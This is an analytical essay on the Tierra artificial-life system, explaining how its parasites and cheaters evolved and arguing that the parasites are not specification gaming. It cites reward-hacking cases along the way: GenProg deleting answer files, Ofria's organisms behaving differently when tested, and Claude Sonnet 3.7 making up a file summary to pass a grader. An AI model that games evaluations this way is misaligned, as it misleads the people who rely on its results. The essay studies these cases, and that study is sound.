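# Tierra's evolved parasites as evidence that optimization finds unintended exploits

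## Tierra's rules and its first program

Tierra is an artificial world of self-copying computer programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware and first ran in January 1990. Random errors altered the programs as they copied themselves, the altered programs competed for memory and processor time, and soon some were reproducing by running their neighbours' code. Ray had not programmed this behaviour. People who study AI cite the episode as an early case of an optimizing process reaching a result in a way its designer had not specified. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retold it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of cases in which evolving programs surprised researchers. How well the episode supports that point depends a good deal on what Tierra's rules permitted and what Ray wanted from them.

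### Machine code and virtual computers

A processor runs a program as machine code, which is a row of numbers in memory. Each number stands for one instruction, a very small operation such as adding one to a value or copying a value from one place to another. The processor keeps the few values it is working on in slots called registers. Another slot, the instruction pointer, holds the memory address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, carries it out, moves the pointer forward by one and repeats. A jump instruction breaks this sequence by putting a different address in the pointer. The processor runs whatever is at the pointer's address, regardless of which program that memory belongs to.

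For Tierra, Ray designed a computer that has never existed as hardware and wrote an ordinary program to imitate it. His self-copying programs, which he called creatures, run on this virtual computer. Each creature has its own virtual processor, with two registers for addresses, two for numbers, a flag that records errors, a stack that holds up to ten values, and an instruction pointer.

### What Ray was after

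Ray had spent years studying rain forest plants in Costa Rica, and he wanted to see evolution produce variety. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his plan to start with a hand-written program that could already copy itself and let it evolve through mutation and competition. He modeled this on the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new body forms that he dated to 600 million years ago. He was less interested in the origin of life, which Steen Rasmussen, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already studying. Rasmussen used a soup of machine instructions from which he hoped self-copying would arise unaided.

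Ray considered a system alive if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. He thought synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its maker had not designed or anticipated, so unplanned results were part of the purpose from the start. Ray wrote in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that all his work so far concerned "wild" algorithms, creatures that "do no useful work".

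Ray did not expect results soon. Most of the artificial-life researchers he visited at Los Alamos in October 1989 told him that random changes to machine code would produce only junk. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalled that he saw his first creature as a starting point and expected to spend years redesigning the computer and writing better programs to run on it. He had written that creature to test the simulator, but it seeded the first run, on the night of 3 January 1990, and he never had to write another.

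### Why the computer was virtual

Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that Ray originally planned to release his creatures into the memory of a real, isolated personal computer, with a "containment facility" label on it and metal bars across the disk drive and serial port. Carelessness or sabotage could still have carried them to other machines. In November 1988 a Cornell student had released the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that spread across the network even though it could not evolve. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two of the Los Alamos researchers, suggested using a virtual computer with a language that would work nowhere else. Outside Tierra, a creature would then be only data and could not run.

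In the 1991 paper, Ray called the danger of evolving viruses the most urgent reason for the design. His later account in *The Virtual Machine* (Ray, 1996) was more measured. He thought that programs evolving on a modified real computer might spread to others of the same kind, but would probably stop evolving there, and perhaps stop reproducing, unless someone had modified those machines too. He also had a practical reason for the design. Real machine code would tie the experiment to one make of hardware and go out of date with it, whereas he could move a virtual computer to new machines as they appeared.

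Ray acknowledged that a more basic obstacle might make both of these concerns moot. Ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost none of the possible programs work, so a random change to a working program almost certainly breaks it. If every random change breaks the program, nothing evolves and there is nothing to contain.

Ray looked for the cause by comparing the machine language of Intel's processors with the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter words, which stand for 20 amino acids. Real machine instructions are generally 16 to 32 bits long, which gives tens of thousands to billions of patterns, largely because many instructions contain numbers. Ray removed the numbers and gave Tierra's language 32 instructions of five bits each. Five bits make exactly 32 patterns, so flipping any bit always produces another valid instruction. A creature that needs a number has to build it in a register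 by flipping the lowest bit and shifting the bits to the left. When an instruction makes no sense in its context, the processor sets the error flag and goes on to the next one.

This worked, though Ray could not say why. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he conceded that he had no data for the link between brittleness and the number of patterns. He had tried only one language, so although it evolved, he could not tell which of its features mattered. He later tested three more instruction sets, which evolved in different ways and to different degrees, but this did not settle the question.

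### Addressing by template

A jump normally carries the address of its destination, so taking the numbers out left jumps without one. Ray borrowed a replacement from molecular biology. A protein has a surface shape that fits a complementary shape on another molecule, and the two drift about until they meet, so the protein does not need the other molecule's coordinates to bind to it.

In Tierra, two of the 32 instructions do nothing when the processor runs them. Ray called them NOP-0 and NOP-1, for "no operation". A short run of them forms a template. Suppose a creature's code contains a jump followed by the template 0001. The system swaps each 0 for a 1 and each 1 for a 0, which gives 1110, and searches outward from the jump in both directions for the nearest 1110. The processor then continues from the end of that pattern. If the system finds no match within a set distance, generally 200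 to 400 instructions, it raises the error flag and ignores the jump.

The search can cross the boundaries between creatures. Ray's first creature was 80 instructions long, much shorter than the search distance, so when a creature of that size has no match in its own code, the search continues into its neighbours' code.

### Memory, time and death

All creatures in Tierra share one area of memory, the soup, which held 60,000 instructions in most of Ray's early work. Tierra's operating system, which allocates memory and processor time, allows only the creature that holds a block of memory to write to it, but any creature may read and run the code there. The parasites that evolved later depended on this rule. Ray compared the arrangement to a semi-permeable membrane around a cell.

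Ray included the protected half of the rule so that his creatures would stay intact long enough to evolve. In Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory, coherent structures tend to demolish one another on contact. A creature can hold at most two blocks at a time, the mother cell it was born in and the daughter cell in which it builds its offspring. On the open half of the rule, Ray wrote in the 1991 paper, after the first runs, that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which relations between creatures are possible, and he listed parasite and host among the examples.

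Processor time comes from a routine that Ray called the slicer. It goes round the creatures in a circle and lets each one run a small number of instructions before moving on. Ray could make that number depend on a creature's size:

slice ∝ (size)^p

With p equal to 1, a creature twice as long gets twice as many instructions per turn but has about twice as much code to copy, so length gives no advantage or disadvantage. A higher p favours long creatures, and a lower p favours short ones. At p = 0, for example, every creature gets the same slice, so short ones finish a copy in fewer turns.

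Once creatures fill a set share of the soup, typically 80%, the reaper starts killing whichever one is at the head of a queue. Newborns join at the back. A creature that triggers an error moves one place toward the head, unless the creature ahead of it has made more errors, and a creature that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions can move back one place. Badly broken programs therefore die early, and for the rest the chance of death rises with age. The reaper kills a creature by taking away its memory rights and processor time, but the creature's code stays in the soup until something writes over it.

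Variation has to come from errors, and since computers make almost none, Ray added them. At the background rate, the system flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, which Ray likened to damage from cosmic rays. Copying is more error-prone, with one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an 80-instruction creature, that means one copying error in every 12 to 31 offspring. Instructions also occasionally misfire. For example, an instruction that should add one to a register sometimes adds two, or nothing. A misfire does not directly change the genome, but it can cause a creature to produce offspring that differ from it.

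### The ancestor

Every standard run starts with one copy of the program that Ray called the ancestor. Its formal name is 0080aaa, for its length in instructions and its place in the list of genotypes of that length. Of its 80 instructions 48 are no-operations, which make up twelve templates of four instructions each. The rest do the following:

1. The ancestor searches backward for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and stores the address.
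2. It searches forward for 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its own size.
3. It requests a free block of that size for the daughter cell.
4. It calls its copy procedure, which starts with the pattern 1100. A call is a jump that leaves a return address on the stack, so that the pointer can come back when the procedure is done. The procedure copies one instruction from mother to daughter, lowers a counter that started at 80, moves on to the next instruction and repeats until the counter reaches zero.
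5. It executes the divide instruction. The daughter gets a processor and a place in both queues, and the mother loses the right to write to the daughter's block. The mother then jumps back to step 3.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions the first time it replicates. Later replications take 813, because it keeps its address and size in its registers and does not measure itself again. It executes ten instructions for each one it copies, and copying accounts for nearly all of the total.

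In step 4 the ancestor reaches its copy procedure as it reaches everything else, by searching for the nearest matching template. In an intact ancestor the nearest 1100 is twelve instructions after the call, inside its own code. The rules do not require the match to be in the caller's own code, and the parasites later reproduced by making this same call and reaching a neighbour's copy procedure.

After some 400,000 executed instructions, the soup holds about 375 creatures and the reaper begins removing creatures. The adults then take up half the soup, and unfinished daughter cells take up most of the other space in use. Ray's laptop executed 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so this took about two minutes. At first, most creatures in a full soup reproduce only once before they die.

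### Selection without a score

Most evolutionary software works differently. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate, aiming for a trait such as speed. In software, a fitness function replaces the breeder. It is a formula that scores each candidate. An engineer who wants a walking robot might score each control program by how far the robot gets before it falls, and let the best scorers produce the next generation. Ray (1997), in *Genetic Algorithms*, stressed that the candidates in such a system do not copy themselves. The software evaluates them and then copies the ones that score well.

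Tierra has no such formula. A creature that makes more copies before the reaper kills it leaves more descendants, so its genotype becomes more common. *Creativity in Evolution* groups Tierra with other models in which selection follows simply from limits on the resources individuals need. Ray thought this would make evolution more inventive. He also quoted a warning from Cariani, a theorist of emergence, that devices that evolve their own criteria would not be useful for human purposes, because those criteria might well diverge from ours.

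Ray influenced which creatures succeeded, because his slicer setting determined whether short or long ones did better and his reaper penalised errors. He told Levy that at the outset selection favours "efficiency towards the size bias we set up". He also saw that one could turn Tierra into a breeding programme by inserting useful software into the creatures and having the slicer give each of them processor time according to how well its copy performed. That would have been a fitness function in the ordinary sense, but the early runs had nothing like it.

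What counts as success can also shift during a run, even if no one changes a setting. The first creature in an empty soup can do better only by copying itself in fewer steps. Once the soup is full, most of the memory within reach of a template search holds other creatures' code, which any creature can read and run.

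## How the parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters worked

Flipping a single bit can turn the ancestor into a creature that reproduces only by running its neighbours' code. Ray identified the bit and published the ancestor's full code, with instructions numbered 0 to 79, so a reader can trace the flip's effect step by step.

### The first parasite

The ancestor has a copy-procedure template, 1100, at instructions 40 to 43 and an end marker, 1110, at instructions 75 to 78. The two patterns differ only in the third position, which in the copy-procedure template is instruction 42, a NOP-0. Flipping that instruction's lowest bit makes it a NOP-1, which changes the template to 1110, the same as the end marker.

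When a creature born with this mutation measures itself, the search for its end stops at instruction 40 instead of 75. It calculates its length as 45, so it requests a block of 45 instructions and fills it with instructions 0 to 44. Ray named the offspring 0045aaa.

The listing also implies that the 80-instruction mutant was already a parasite, which Ray did not mention. The mutant still contains all the code for copying, but it has lost the label 1100, and that pattern occurs nowhere else in its genome. When it calls the copy procedure, the search has to continue into a neighbour's code. The parasite 0045aaa is this mutant without the code it could no longer reach.

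0045aaa can still measure itself, request memory, call a copy procedure and divide. If an ancestor lies within the search limit, the call takes the parasite's instruction pointer into the ancestor's copy procedure. That procedure copies whatever the running processor's registers point to. Because the processor is the parasite's, the ancestor's code copies the parasite's 45 instructions into the parasite's daughter cell. The return address on the parasite's stack then brings the pointer back to the parasite, which divides.

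The host loses nothing directly, because its own processor keeps running, its code does not change, and the parasite uses its own processor time for the copying. Ray called these parasites commensal, an ecologist's term for a species that lives off another without harming it. They do compete with their hosts for memory, and they reproduce faster because they have 35 fewer instructions to copy. This avoids about 350 of the 813 instructions the ancestor executes to reproduce. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reported that they reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts.

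0045aaa cannot replicate in a soup of its own kind, because it copies itself by running Ray's original copy loop in another creature's memory. Retellings sometimes mistakenly present it as a self-replicator that evolution had compressed to about half its original length. Tierra did produce compressed self-replicators, and Ray (1996), in *compact code*, put their apparent limit at 22 instructions. One of them, 0022abn, executes 146 instructions for its first replication, compared with the ancestor's 839. Its templates are a single instruction long, and it executes six instructions for each one it copies, improvements that 0045aaa lacks.

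### How long the mutation takes

Ray did not calculate how soon this mutation should appear, but his settings allow a rough estimate. Each birth copies 80 instructions of five bits, or 400 bits, and only one of those bits produces this mutant. With one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, the average number of births per mutant is:

(1,000 to 2,500) ÷ 80 × 400 = 5,000 to 12,500

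At a little over 800 executed instructions per birth, that comes to roughly 4 to 10 million instructions.

Background mutation shortens the wait. It flips one of the soup's 300,000 bits for every 10,000 instructions executed, so it should hit the critical bit in one of the roughly 375 adults about once every 8 million instructions. Some of those adults will die before passing the change on, but flips in unfinished daughter cells should roughly make up for those losses. Together, the two kinds of mutation give an average wait of about 3 to 5 million instructions, or 15 to 25 minutes on Ray's laptop.

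This estimate agrees with Ray's observation that parasites typically begin to emerge "within the first few million instructions". The wait in any one run depends on chance, and Ray offered the flip in instruction 42 only as an example, so other mutations may produce a parasite sooner. Still, the estimate suggests that parasitism did not depend on a lucky accident, because an ordinary run would produce this mutant repeatedly.

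### Resistance and how parasites got past it

Some hosts that were one instruction shorter than the ancestor could resist the parasite. Ray placed one parasite, 0045aaa, between two resistant hosts of genotype 0079aab. The parasite reproduced for a while and then died out. When he used the ancestor as the host instead, host and parasite persisted in a stable cycle. Creatures of length 79 also dominated some freely evolving soups for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Pictures in *immunity* (Ray 1996) show such a takeover. Parasites first make the ordinary hosts rare, then the resistant hosts multiply and confine the parasites to one part of memory, where they decline.

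Ray's 1991 paper did not explain what made 0079aab resistant to parasites, and Ray was unsure how parasites later overcame the resistance. Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally invaded soups dominated by organisms 79 instructions long, so he tested one of these parasites, 0051aao, against 0079aab. The two entered a stable cycle. He then tried the fourteen other genotypes of that length he had catalogued earlier, 0051aaa to 0051aan, and none could invade, which showed that being 51 instructions long was not enough to overcome the resistance.

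0051aao descended from 0045aaa in one step, when seven instructions replaced instruction 39. Ray did not know where the seven came from. A bit flip cannot insert code, but he had noticed that parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between creatures. He suspected that they copied without distinguishing living code from dead or unfinished code, though he had not worked out the mechanism. This shuffling was enough to keep evolution going in a sufficiently complex soup, even without bit flips or misfiring instructions.

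Ray (1994) later partly explained the contest in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, writing that parasites could get round immunity by measuring themselves again before each replication. 0045aaa measures itself only once and then relies on the address and length in its registers. If a host's code overwrote those values, a parasite that measured itself again would recover. That would explain Ray's remark, but he did not describe the hosts' defence in such detail or say whether 0051aao worked this way.

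### Hyper-parasites

Ray (1996) pointed out in *hyper-parasites* that calling a neighbour's copy procedure is risky for the parasite. During copying, the parasite's processor executes the neighbour's instructions. It returns to the parasite's own code only because the ancestor's copy procedure ends with a return instruction.

The hyper-parasite 0080gai differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Its copy procedure ends with a jump to its own reproduction loop instead of a return. This changes nothing for 0080gai itself, because the jump goes where the return would have gone. Unlike the ancestor, 0080gai also measures itself again after every replication.

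A parasite that calls this procedure gets one copy of itself, as Ray explained in 1994. Its instruction pointer then jumps into the loop of the hyper-parasite, 0080gai, and reaches the self-measurement instructions, which put the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 0080gai, while 0080gai keeps reproducing with its own processor.

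A parasite uses only the information in its host's code, whereas a hyper-parasite takes another creature's processor time. Hyper-parasites can also reproduce without parasites, and Ray found that they drove the parasites to extinction.

### Cooperation and cheating

With the parasites gone, closely related hyper-parasites filled the soup. Then came creatures that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Ray called these creatures social and gave 0061acg as his example.

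Like 0080gai, 0061acg goes back to measure itself after each replication. But the jump that should take it to its beginning searches for a template that lies at its end. If a similar creature occupies the memory just before it, the search finds the template at the end of that neighbour. The pointer lands there, runs off the neighbour's end with no important effect, and enters 0061acg at its beginning. Without a similar creature there, both the jump and the replication fail.

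Ray thought this arrangement evolved because it allowed creatures to be shorter. 0061acg is 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because its templates have three instructions instead of four. Three no-operations can form only eight patterns, so the creature has to use some of them for more than one purpose. Catching one another's jumps helps creatures work with so few patterns.

The cheater 0027aab is 27 instructions long and sits in memory between two social creatures, where it intercepts the pointer as it passes from one to the next. When the pointer runs off the end of the creature above, it enters the cheater, which puts its own address and length into the registers. The cheater then sends the pointer into the creature below at a point after the self-measurement instructions, so the false values stay in place. That creature's processor then copies the cheater instead of the creature's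 own genome.

The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or around 17 hours at the million instructions a minute Ray got on larger computers. Not every run goes through all of it. Ray wrote in his 1994 summary that immunity evolved in some runs and that hosts sometimes went on to become hyper-parasites.

Ray (1995), in *Evolution and Entropy*, followed one run of a billion instructions by recording the length of each new genotype that reached 2% of the population. Most were either hosts of 60 to 80 instructions or parasites of 25 to 45. The parasites disappeared and returned several times. Ray attributed their disappearances to new defences in the hosts. He thought the parasites returned when they overcame those defences or when hosts that no longer faced parasites lost their defences.

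### Hosts and parasites as populations

To study how the creatures affected one another's numbers, Ray turned mutation off and required offspring to match their parents, since the parasites' inexact copying would otherwise have kept evolution going. In soups that favoured short creatures, the populations of 0045aaa and the ancestor rose and fell in turn. As the parasites multiplied, hosts became scarce, and most parasites no longer had a copy procedure within reach. Their failed calls counted as errors, so the reaper killed them sooner and the hosts recovered.

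Ray compared this to the Lotka-Volterra cycles that ecologists know from predators and prey. In the standard model, prey grow at a rate a and predators die at a rate d when the other species is absent, and encounters between them reduce the prey and increase the predators. If H is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then:

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

Tierra's parasites do not consume their hosts, so the term bHP can represent only competition for memory. Ray reported the resemblance but did not fit these equations to his data.

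He also tested how hosts of different lengths competed without parasites, starting each soup with one creature of each length. Lengths 79 and 80 coexisted in a stable cycle. Against length 82, the cycle broke down into irregular swings after about 4 million instructions, but neither side gained an advantage. A host of length 93 died out after about 6 million instructions. One of length 89 lasted less than a million, but it was inefficient and needed about 40% more instructions than normal to replicate.

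In a larger community, more host lengths survived when a parasite was present. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 lengths remained, 15 of hosts and one of the parasite. Ray (1995), in *Ecology*, reports that both runs lasted equally long, so the second community had just as much time to lose members.

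Ray wrote that this "seems to be an example" of a keystone effect, in which one species, often a predator, keeps strong competitors from crowding out the rest. But he reported only one run of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference. He also did not show how the parasite protected the longer hosts.

In soups that were still evolving, successful parasites could instead reduce diversity. The billion-instruction run in *Evolution and Entropy* had several abrupt losses of diversity. Ten genotypes each reached at least a fifth of the population, and their peaks appeared to match all the major losses. Nine of the ten were between 23 and 39 instructions long. Ray explained such extinctions in 1994 as often following when parasites got around the hosts' immunity and multiplied rapidly. Diversity recovered as the parasites' descendants diverged.

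Ray also made a pair of creatures that depended on each other, by cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs. Both could measure themselves, but one had only the loop of the copy procedure and the other had only the rest of it, so each could reproduce only with the other's help. He did not know whether such pairs ever evolved on their own.

### When short creatures had no advantage

Ray studied ecology in detail only in soups that favoured short creatures. This matters because the parasites' main advantage was having less to copy, and that advantage largely disappears when processor time is proportional to length.

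Ray's longest size-neutral runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. He raised the search limit to 10,000 so that large creatures could evolve if greater length brought any benefit. Creatures with lengths in the eighties dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within 1 or 2 million instructions, creatures with lengths of about 400 to 800 took over. Long periods with one or two dominant lengths alternated with upheavals, and in the most chaotic upheavals no creature produced offspring even of its own length. Ray described the lengths in these communities but did not report a comparable succession of parasites and hyper-parasites.

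Two of the communities died out. Their genomes had grown about tenfold while the error rate per copied instruction stayed the same, so each birth brought about ten times as many errors. Ray suspected that hardly any creature could still produce an accurate copy.

When the slicer favoured long creatures, genomes usually grew until they levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they grew beyond 23,000.

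Another creature, 0072etq, evolved a way to get extra processor time from the slicer. Ray found it at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions in which each creature's slice equalled the size of its memory block. Its genome was 36 instructions long, but it doubled that number before requesting memory for its offspring. The offspring therefore received a block of 72 and twice the processor time it would have received with a block of 36.

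The doubled length would also have made the copy loop run twice as long as necessary, because the loop counts down from that number. In 0072etq the loop lowers the counter twice for each instruction it copies, so it stops at the right place. The loop also copies three instructions before jumping back to its start, which programmers call unrolling the loop. Even with the extra counting, it executes six instructions for each one it copies, compared with the ancestor's ten.

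## Whether the parasites are a case of specification gaming

Writers on Tierra often call its parasites an exploit, a word that can mean three things. In ecology, one organism exploits another when it lives off the other's resources. In AI research, a system exploits its objective when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In programming, exploiting a bug means gaining something from software that does not work as intended.

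The parasites exploited their hosts in the ecologists' sense, which is how Ray used the word when he wrote that much of Tierra's evolution "consists of the creatures discovering ways to exploit one another". The template search and the memory rules worked as Ray had built them, so the parasites did not exploit a bug. People who cite Tierra as an early case of misbehaving AI suggest that the parasites exploited an objective, but whether they did is less clear.

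### What specification gaming involves

Specification gaming, which AI researchers also call reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) for the AI laboratory DeepMind. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

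GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, provides a clear case of specification gaming. Its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate program passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs on a buggy sorting program, where the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

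Other GenProg experiments went wrong in similar ways. One fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. A candidate deleted the files, and the function, which then had nothing to compare against, gave every candidate a perfect score. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

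In each case, someone wrote a test for a result they wanted, and the evolved program passed the test without producing the result. Researchers who study language models use much the same definition. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. One of their tests gives a model a set of tasks but leaves one task's file empty. The grading code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the article that should have been in the file.

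### How Lehman and colleagues classified the parasites

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes, and they made the contributors co-authors, so Ray is one of the paper's 53 authors. They sorted the anecdotes into four rough groups:

- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. GenProg's empty list is in this group.
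- Unintended debugging, where evolution makes use of an unknown bug. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, evolved controllers produced a braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.
- Exceeded expectations, where a legitimate solution goes beyond what the experimenter thought possible. When researchers asked for a way to walk with none of a six-legged robot's feet touching the ground, the evolved robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.
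- Convergence with biology, where a digital system produces something familiar from nature.

The parasites are in the biology group. Lehman and colleagues write that Tierra's organisms "unexpectedly exploited" template addressing by matching templates in other creatures' genomes. A few sentences later they use "exploitation" for what the parasites did to their hosts, so their account describes both a feature of the system and other creatures as exploited.

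The biology group also includes a case in which evolution hindered programmers, so being in the group does not prove that an outcome suited the experimenter. Evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code, which does not raise their scores. But mutations that land in the junk do no harm, so programs with more junk have more offspring that still work. Over time, the programs become slow to run and to improve.

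When Lehman and colleagues discuss AI safety, however, they rely on the anecdotes about misspecified fitness functions. They note that safety researchers worry about reward functions that look sensible but produce perverse results, and they offer these anecdotes as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will encourage. They do not mention Tierra in that passage.

### The parasites in lists of AI misbehaviour

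Stuart Armstrong's *The many ways AIs behave badly* (2018) summarised the paper for readers interested in AI risk but did not keep its four groups. He listed six ways in which current agents "already (mis)behave", including parasitism in Tierra, cheating on tests, exploiting bugs and crashing an opponent's program. He also listed the elbow-walking robot, although Lehman and colleagues considered it a legitimate solution. Armstrong did not argue for including either parasitism or the robot, and his brackets around "mis" suggest that he was using the word loosely.

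Armstrong also pointed his readers to a list of specification gaming examples maintained by Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the DeepMind post. She checks each example against the definition and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. A copy of the list stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, does not include Tierra. It has 14 entries from Lehman and colleagues, seven from their category of misspecified fitness functions and seven from unintended debugging.

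Krakovna credits the paper as her source for a dozen entries, so she had the anecdote available, and everything she took from it involves a flawed measure or a fault in the experimental setup. This does not prove that she considered the parasites and rejected them.

### The missing objective

Tierra had no fitness function, so Ray had no objective to specify badly. With GenProg, one can compare the test score with what the researchers wanted and see that the two differed. Tierra had only the number of descendants, which didn't measure any intended result. The parasites therefore don't meet the definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, which requires an evaluation function.

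Karl Sims's virtual creatures are an intermediate case. They compete for possession of a block, a goal fixed from outside, but each creature's chance of reaching it depends on its opponent. Ray (1996) therefore classed selection in that system as partly natural. Creatures in such a system could exploit both each other and a badly written goal.

Ray's memory rules also allowed creatures to run one another's code, and he expected some exploitation, at least in general terms. He wrote in 1991 that freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that people "would never think of". He published this after parasites had appeared, so it is weak evidence of what he expected beforehand. Even if he did expect exploitation, the form it took could still have surprised him.

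Even if producing descendants counted as Tierra's objective, the parasites would not fit DeepMind's definition well, because specification gaming means missing the intended outcome. Ray wanted evolution to produce variety that he had not designed, and the parasites were part of that variety. How researchers respond to a surprise often indicates what they wanted. Ray kept the open memory rule and studied the parasites, whereas GenProg's users changed their fitness functions or banned the behaviour that had surprised them.

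### The environment as part of the specification

The best argument for counting the parasites as specification gaming comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. They count a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They attribute such cases to a false assumption in the design, usually about a detail the designer never considered.

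Ray may have assumed that programs would use template search only within their own code. The ancestor uses templates only in this way, and Ray modeled the search on proteins that meet inside a single cell. Lehman and colleagues, including Ray, call the parasites' use of templates unexpected.

This makes it plausible that Ray overlooked something, but the walking robot was supposed to walk and slid along the ground instead. Tierra had no comparable task that the parasites failed to do, even if the environment counts as part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end. At the other is Move 37, a pivotal move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and that surprised experts. The researchers have no objective way to separate the two kinds, so the classification depends largely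 on what the designer wanted. Given what Ray wanted, the parasites belong nearer to Move 37.

The same mechanism could have produced specification gaming if Ray had carried out his plan to insert useful software into creatures and reward them for how well it worked. A creature could have lost its own copy of the software and called a neighbour's instead. If the reward depended only on the results, the creature would still have earned it, but an engineer who extracted its code would have got nothing useful.

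Ray did not discuss whether the parasites are a case of specification gaming in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He did suggest that the sharing of code fragments, as in parasitism, could be seen as a technique for programming parallel computers. He also noted that most interactions in Tierra were adversarial. For large applications, he preferred a multicellular design in which many cells would cooperate on one problem.

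### Rules that serve a purpose

An experiment by Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, shows how specification gaming can arise even among organisms that copy themselves. His organisms could run their code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving to isolate that effect. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

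Replication rates stayed constant and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random inputs of the main environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could use the task to replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage as the experiment ran and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

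Lehman and colleagues put this case among the misspecified fitness functions, and Krakovna's list includes it. Ofria had not given the organisms a score to maximise, but they satisfied a rule he had written while defeating its purpose. Tierra's lack of a fitness function therefore does not settle whether its parasites are a case of specification gaming. That also depends on whether they defeated the purpose of any of Ray's rules.

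The parasites do not seem to have gamed the specification. They left their hosts' code intact, as Ray intended when he barred creatures from writing to each other's memory, and the reaper still removed parasites whose calls to host code failed.

The creature 0072etq, which doubled its memory block and so got twice the share of processor time, is a better candidate for specification gaming. The slicer set that share by the size of the block, which Ray noted "usually corresponds" to the length of the genome, but in 0072etq it did not. Ray calculated that, relative to its share, 0072etq in effect executed only three instructions for each one it copied, compared with the ancestor's ten. He presented this as an impressive optimization and did not call it cheating, but the slicer's measure no longer matched what it stood for, much as happened with GenProg's tests.

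PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation by Larry Yaeger, is harder to classify. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, its creatures needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. One species became sedentary and spent most of its time mating, then ate the offspring or mated with them to produce more offspring to eat. The entry mentions no score or test, so this behavior fits the definition only if the energy rules count as a specification.

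Yaeger's cannibals could be counted as specification gaming. If the energy requirement was meant to make creatures find food, births that used no energy undermined it, because parents could create food from nothing. Tierra's parasites had no such supply, since every instruction they ran used their own processor time. But they did avoid having to carry and copy a copy procedure, so the difference is not large. If Yaeger, like Ray, mainly wanted to see what natural selection would produce, he may have welcomed the cannibals as much as Ray welcomed the parasites. The designer's intent is clearer in another entry, where the programmer of an evolution game removed a strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves.

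### Cariani's warning

The theorist Peter Cariani's concept of emergence fits the parasites better than specification gaming does. He proposed that a system shows emergence when it stops behaving as an observer's model of it predicts. He distinguished emergence in a system's computations, in how it measures and acts on the world, and in the criteria that control selection, and he called the last kind pragmatic emergence. Ray considered pragmatic emergence the most difficult kind to achieve, and he argued in his 1991 paper that Tierra had achieved it.

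Ray explained the idea with marine algae that lived before herbivores existed. Their success depended partly on turning sunlight into new cells efficiently. Once some algae began to engulf others, it also depended on catching prey or avoiding capture. Tierra changed in a similar way once creatures could gain by using one another's code or by resisting having their own used.

Cariani had developed his analysis for robotics. He warned that evolving criteria might diverge from ours, which is a different problem from specification gaming. GenProg's test for sorted output stayed the same, and the evolved program satisfied it in an unwanted way. In Tierra, the standard of success changed as the creatures evolved. Ray had given them no task, so the change did not defeat any purpose of his, but a robot whose criteria changed in this way could stop doing the job it was built for.

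## What the parasites show about other optimizing systems

Even if the parasites were not specification gaming, they could still be evidence about AI. Armstrong left the reasoning implicit when he put them on his list, but it needs three premises:

1. Nobody programmed the parasites' behaviour into Tierra.
2. The parasites arose because selection rewards whatever copies itself, and other creatures' code was a usable resource.
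3. AI systems resemble Tierra in the respects that produced this result.

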